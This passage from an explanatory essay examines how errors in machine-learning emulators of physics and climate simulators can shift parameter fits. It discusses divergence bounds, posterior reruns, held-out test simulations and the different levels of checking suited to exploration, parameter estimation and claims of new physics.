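Their test on real data may be more informative than the bound. They trained the detector only on simulations, then ran it on collisions that the CMS experiment recorded in 2012. It accepted real events as normal about as often as simulated ones, so the real data did not look like the product of an attack. A team that uses an emulator could similarly check how close its fit comes to the bad inputs that an attack has found.

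### Accuracy where the analysis needs it

A natural answer to all these worst cases is that an emulator has to be accurate only near the parameters that fit the data. Bevins and colleagues make this idea precise. They assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent between data points, that the signal changes almost linearly with the parameters near the best fit, and that the emulator error hardly varies there. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the correct posterior and the emulator's then obeys

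D ≤ (N/2) × (emulator error / noise)²

where N is the number of data points. D is again half the square of the shift if the posterior keeps its width, so

largest possible shift = √N × (emulator error / noise)

With 490 data points, an emulator error of 0.99 millikelvin and noise of 5 millikelvin, the shift could be as large as 4.4σ. The measured shifts were much smaller because an error moves the fit only to the extent that it resembles the effect of changing a parameter. With eight parameters and 490 data points, an error with a random shape would have only about 1.6% of its squared size in the eight directions that correspond to parameter changes. That would give a shift of about 0.6σ, not far from the largest one that Bevins and colleagues found.

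The average error alone therefore leaves a wide range of possible outcomes, and it cannot easily explain what Dorigo Jones and colleagues found. At 25 millikelvin, an error of 1.25 millikelvin could shift the fit by at most 1.1σ. For a discrepancy of 3σ, either the emulator's error near the true parameters would have to be at least twice its average, or one of the assumptions would have to fail. An error of that size would not be rare, since the emulator that Bevins and colleagues used had more than three times its average error for one test signal in twenty.

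The formula also shows that an experiment with more data points needs a more accurate emulator, even if the noise in each measurement stays the same. To keep D below 1, the emulator error has to be less than 14% of the noise for 100 data points and less than 1.4% for 10,000.

This answer is weak because the team uses the emulator to find the best fit. The emulator in the later study was wrong by 26 millikelvin on its worst test signal. If that were the real signal and the noise were 25 millikelvin, the bound would allow a shift of 23σ. The linear formula would no longer be reliable for so large a shift, but the fit could clearly end up far from the truth, in a region where the emulator happens to be accurate. The team would then find that its emulator worked well at the inferred parameters, even though those parameters were wrong.

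Bevins and colleagues compared the two posteriors for a single set of true parameters, where the emulator did well. Repeating the comparison for signals from the worst 5% of the test set would better show how often an emulator can distort a fit.

### Rerunning the simulator on the answer

The second premise of the confirmation-bias argument is that full simulations take too much computation to repeat for every result. This is true of repeating a whole analysis, but a team can check its answer with far fewer runs. It draws N independent samples from the posterior the emulator produced, runs the simulator at each one, and counts how many fail a standard it chose in advance.

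As with held-out tests, if none of the N samples fails, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3/N of all such samples would fail. The table gives this limit, the higher limit if one sample fails, and the computing time SIROCCO would need if every run were one of its shortest.

| Simulator runs | Limit if none fails | Limit if one fails | Time for SIROCCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 10 to 20 core-hours |
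| 30 | 10% | 15% | 30 to 60 core-hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 300 to 600 core-hours |

A full fit with SIROCCO would take 100,000 runs, and the largest check in the table needs only 0.3% as many. The premise still holds for simulations like those behind GokuNEmu and Manticore. Thirty full-resolution runs for GokuNEmu would nearly double the number of large simulations its builders have run. Ten runs for the larger of the two Manticore reconstructions of the nearby universe would take about 6.5 million processor-hours.

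The samples have to be independent. A sampling program usually moves in small steps, so 300 consecutive samples may all come from nearly the same place and give only as much information as a few independent ones. The team should take samples that are far apart in the sequence.

The reruns also give more than a pass or a fail. For each sample, the team can compute how well the simulator's output matches the data and subtract the emulator's result:

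δ = log-likelihood with the simulator − log-likelihood with the emulator

If δ is the same for every sample, the posterior stays the same, because a constant cancels when the posterior is normalized. Bevins and colleagues show that for small errors, D is about half the variance of δ. If the error simply shifts the posterior, the shift in sigmas is about equal to the standard deviation of δ, so a standard deviation of 0.3 means a shift of roughly 0.3σ. The formula strictly requires samples from the correct posterior, but samples from the emulator's posterior can be used if the two posteriors are close.

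A team that decides on these reruns before it sees its result will also avoid the bias that Hogg and Villar describe, because it will check an expected answer as carefully as a surprising one. Particle physicists already do something similar when they design an analysis without looking at the data in the region where a signal would appear, so that their hopes can't influence their choices.

But the check can't detect regions that the emulator wrongly excludes, because every sample comes from the emulator's own posterior. Suppose the correct posterior has two equally probable peaks, and the emulator is accurate at one but so wrong at the other that the fit excludes it. All 300 samples will come from the first peak and pass. The team can correctly state that fewer than 1% of such samples would fail, even though the fit has missed half of the correct posterior.

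The opposite mistake is easier to catch. In the stellar example, an emulator with too little training data produced false peaks in the inferred mass. Many samples would come from those peaks, and the reruns would show that they don't fit.

The divergence D does increase when the emulator misses a peak, because it averages over the correct posterior. If the emulator gives zero probability to a region that the correct posterior includes, D is infinite. But computing D directly requires samples from the correct posterior, which the team had no practical way to obtain.

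Held-out simulations can help find missing regions without any new runs. The team adds noise to a held-out simulation, treats it as data, fits it with the emulator, and checks whether the posterior includes the true parameters. Over many held-out simulations, the 95% range should include the truth about 95% of the time. An emulator that wrongly excludes part of the parameter range will fail this check for simulations from that part. Bevins and colleagues had 2,000 test signals that could serve this purpose. However, the check can't cover a region that contains no test simulations.

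The team can also fit its data again with the noise deliberately set too high. This gives a broader posterior, and running the simulator at points from its outer parts might reveal regions that the emulator wrongly excluded. This check could still miss a distant region where the emulator is badly wrong.

### What different uses demand

How much of this checking a team should do depends on what it uses the emulator for. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* that no single accuracy score can show whether an emulator is good enough, because that depends on the task. An emulator that predicts daily averages may score well and still be of little use for forecasting wind power, which depends on changes within the day. A researcher who studies extreme weather needs evidence that the emulator reproduces the extremes, and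 a low average error doesn't provide it.

Exploration needs the least checking. If a team uses an emulator to pick promising designs or interesting parameters and then runs the simulator on each one, the simulator will expose any false leads. Hogg and Villar likewise accept machine learning as a source of hypotheses, as long as scientists can test them by methods they understand. The main risk is that the emulator may wrongly reject a good candidate, which the team then never simulates. If missing a good candidate would be serious, the team can also simulate a random sample of the rejected ones.

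A team that estimates parameters within the training range also needs test simulations that played no part in training, because the emulator's error becomes part of the published uncertainty. Bevins and colleagues point out that several earlier studies of the 21-centimetre signal measured accuracy on the same simulations they had used to decide when to stop training, which makes an emulator look more accurate than it is.

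The team also has to include the emulator error in the fit. *Bayesian error propagation for neural-net based parameter inference* (2022) argues that this is essential for the next generation of cosmological surveys. In its tests, the size of the network's error did not depend on where the input lay in the parameter range, so a single error distribution could cover the whole range. A single distribution would not work for the stellar emulators, whose errors were concentrated along a ridge.

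Some recent 21-centimetre studies add the squared emulator error to the squared noise, which gives little protection. With 25 millikelvin of noise and 1 millikelvin of emulator error, the combined error is only 25.02 millikelvin, so the posterior hardly widens. Yet if the emulator error has the same shape as the effect of a parameter, it can shift the fit by almost 0.9σ over 490 data points. The sum treats the emulator error as independent at each data point, when it may well be similar at neighbouring ones. Posterior reruns would reveal such a shift, and 30 to 300 of them seem a reasonable minimum when the simulator is fast enough.

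Claims of new physics need the strictest checks, partly because they depend on the far tail of the posterior. If an emulator shifts a result by 0.3σ, D is only 0.045, which would be negligible for most parameter estimates. But the same shift can turn a 4.7σ result into a 5σ one and cut the p-value by a factor of about 4.5. Posterior reruns can't test this directly, because a set of 300 samples is unlikely to include any near 5σ from the centre.

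A team with a surprising result knows which excluded region matters most. The team in Experiment B should run the simulator with ordinary neutrino masses and adjust the other parameters to fit the data as well as possible. If the simulator fits much better there than the emulator did, the anomaly came from the emulator. This may take a few dozen runs, but it is far less work than repeating the whole analysis. For simulations too slow even for this, a hybrid method such as COCA, which computes some of the real forces, could provide a partial check.

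A claim of new physics may also depend on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Schmidt and colleagues see a similar difficulty in predicting future climate. Climate emulators do not explicitly represent processes such as the loss of sea ice, which makes the ocean absorb more sunlight and melts more ice, so they may fail as the climate moves away from the conditions in their training data. A physical model also makes it easier to study what would have happened under different conditions, because a scientist can change one part of it and leave the rest alone. In cosmology, nobody should expect an emulator trained only on ordinary gravity to predict the effects of a different law of gravity.

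Climate scientists seem to be cautious about using emulators for new results. Schmidt and colleagues found that only two of the 60 papers that had cited ACE2, an emulator of the atmosphere, by June 2026 used it in a practical application to produce new knowledge. They attribute the slow uptake of emulators partly to a lack of trust and partly to practical obstacles, such as unfamiliar software. Climate scientists can often use existing simulations instead, but researchers have less choice in many 21-centimetre analyses, where a fit with the full simulator would take far too long.

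Experiment A is harder to check than Experiment B. Its result would be wrong if the emulator had excluded an unexpected value that actually fits the data, and there may be many such values to test. The team could test its published limits by running the simulator just outside the range that its fit allows, but this would miss a separate peak farther away. Even if both teams do the same number of posterior reruns, Experiment B's team has a better idea of where else to look because its result is surprising.
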